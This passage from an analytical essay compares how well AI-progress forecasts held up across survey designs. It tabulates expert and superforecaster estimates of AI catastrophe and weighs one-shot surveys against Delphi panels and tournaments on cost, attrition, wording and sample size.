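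Measured in years, the one-shot survey had the largest error. Its median date was about 28 years after OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. But a question about the distant future leaves more room for a large error than one about next year's test scores. It is fairer to compare the probabilities that each group gave to what happened. By that measure, the mass survey's respondents, the tournament's participants, who had deliberated, and one informed individual were all surprised to roughly the same degree on mathematics. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, the survey's 50% chance by 2054 would imply about 4% by September 2026. That falls between the chances that the tournament's superforecasters (2.3%) and domain experts (8.6%) had given to AI's gold-level performance at the Olympiad. Todd, who follows AI closely and is a LEAP panellist,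 had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance of being solved by AI by the end of 2027.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. This conclusion fits his argument in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also reports his own misses, and the errors in the table are all in the same direction.

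The forecasters underestimated the pace of some developments, but Todd thinks most of them were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Overall, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, although it too underestimated revenue.

At the start of 2025, AI Digest ran a one-shot survey inviting people to forecast AI progress over the year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the questions help to track a view of the future like that of *AI 2027*, so the survey probably attracted people who already followed the subject. Their success on benchmarks, compared with LEAP's misses, suggests that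 a short horizon and close attention to the field may matter more than survey design. The comparison can't prove this, because the two groups answered different questions.

### Catastrophe estimates side by side

The table puts estimates of catastrophe from different designs in order of date.

| Exercise | Panel | Threshold | Horizon | Aggregation rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference poll, 2008 | Attendees | Human extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | Median | 5% |
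| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 respondents | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Long run | Mean | 18% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median | 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median | 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 11 forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI, barring an earlier catastrophe | 2100 | Geometric mean of odds, without the highest and lowest answers | 25% |
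| Good Judgment, 2023 | Superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Median | 1% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | Median | 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned people | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | Median | 20% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median | 5% |
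| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same 1,321 | The same | No date | Mean | 16.2% |
| Delphi study of 24 risks, 2025 | Specialists in one risk, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean | 21.5% |

The rows in this table measure outcomes of different severity, so they can't be ranked from most to least worried. The Delphi specialists gave a slightly higher estimate than the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, but a year of expensive cyberattacks could meet the Delphi study's threshold, while the concerned group was estimating the chance that civilisation ends for good. The Delphi study has one of the highest numbers in the table partly because its threshold is the lowest.

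A reader also can't simply convert a forecast for one horizon into a forecast for another. If the risk were the same every year, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 would amount to about 0.2% over five years. Few of them can have assumed a constant risk, since an AI able to kill everyone may not exist for some time. They probably placed most of the 3% in later decades, but the published figure doesn't show which ones.

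The two AI Impacts rows come from the same people's answers to the same question, but the mean is more than three times the median. The choice between mean and median can also determine whether opinion seems to have changed. On another question, about extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 while the median stayed at 5%.

The adversarial collaboration gives the best reason for caution. Its two groups were very far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics' estimate is the lowest in the table. The groups were much closer when Rosenberg's team asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

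The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament can be compared directly because they answered the same question at the same time, under the same rule. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore a real difference of opinion. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration can be compared for the same reason. Comparing results between exercises would require at least one identically worded question in every study.

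### What structure costs

A careful process takes time, so the panels are small. For a view that half of a population holds, the margin of error is about three percentage points with a random sample of 1,321 people and about 30 with a random sample of 11. Samples of experts are rarely random, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases, but even a random panel of 11 would be too small to show what a profession thinks. Money also limits panel size. SaferAI spent $10,000 on one scenario with nine participating experts, or about $1,100 each, while AI Impacts pays its respondents $50.

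The Delphi study also lost a larger share of its participants partway through. AI Impacts loses most of its potential respondents before they begin, but 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. In the 272-expert Delphi study, 21% did not finish all the rounds. AI Impacts calculated a worst case for its own survey, in which the missing 5% were the least worried people. The true median would then be at the 47.5th percentile of the remaining answers, where the answer is still 5%. With a loss of 21%, the true median could be as low as the 37th percentile. Delphi organisers can at least check whether the people who left were less worried, because they have their first-round answers.

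The organisers of a long exercise make more decisions than those of a one-shot survey, and each decision can influence the result. For example, LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to the truth. The average expert answered 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel, not a probability.

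Predicting how many panellists will say that AI progress will be rapid is different from estimating the chance that it will be. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but knows that 23% of her colleagues will exaggerate and say it will be rapid, would answer 23% even though she thinks the chance of rapid progress is zero. The institute corrected the wording in its report after critics on a forum objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). AI Impacts can make the same kind of mistake, but its survey questions barely change from year to year, so critics have had longer to find the problems.

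Discussion can also pressure people to agree, which doesn't happen when respondents work alone. This may have happened at SaferAI's workshop, where each of the two groups settled on its own argument. It seems to be a small problem so far in the debate about extinction risk from AI, since neither the tournament nor the adversarial collaboration brought the two sides close together. It is a more serious concern in Delphi studies that report consensus as their main result.

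### When to use a one-shot survey

A one-shot survey is better than an expert panel for measuring how common an opinion is. According to AI Impacts, people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. In the 2023 survey, 58% of about 2,700 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation disagreed, nearly 1,600 published AI researchers held this view, which a panel of 20 could not have shown. This argument doesn't require their forecasts to be accurate, and AI Impacts does not claim that they are.

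Large surveys are also better for testing questions. Grace's team could discover the gap between tasks and occupations only because it had enough respondents to give each version of the question to hundreds of people. The organiser of a Delphi study could first run such a survey to find out which wordings confuse people before taking up a small panel's time.

A survey's large sample also helps with comparisons between groups. In 2023 women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America. A panel of a dozen experts would be too small to detect such differences reliably.

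Surveys can also be quick, which matters when opinion may be changing from month to month. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Concern may have risen sharply, but comparing these figures doesn't measure the change, because the first question was about a policy and the second was about which pace of progress would make people feel hopeful. Measuring it would require a survey that repeats one of the questions word for word.
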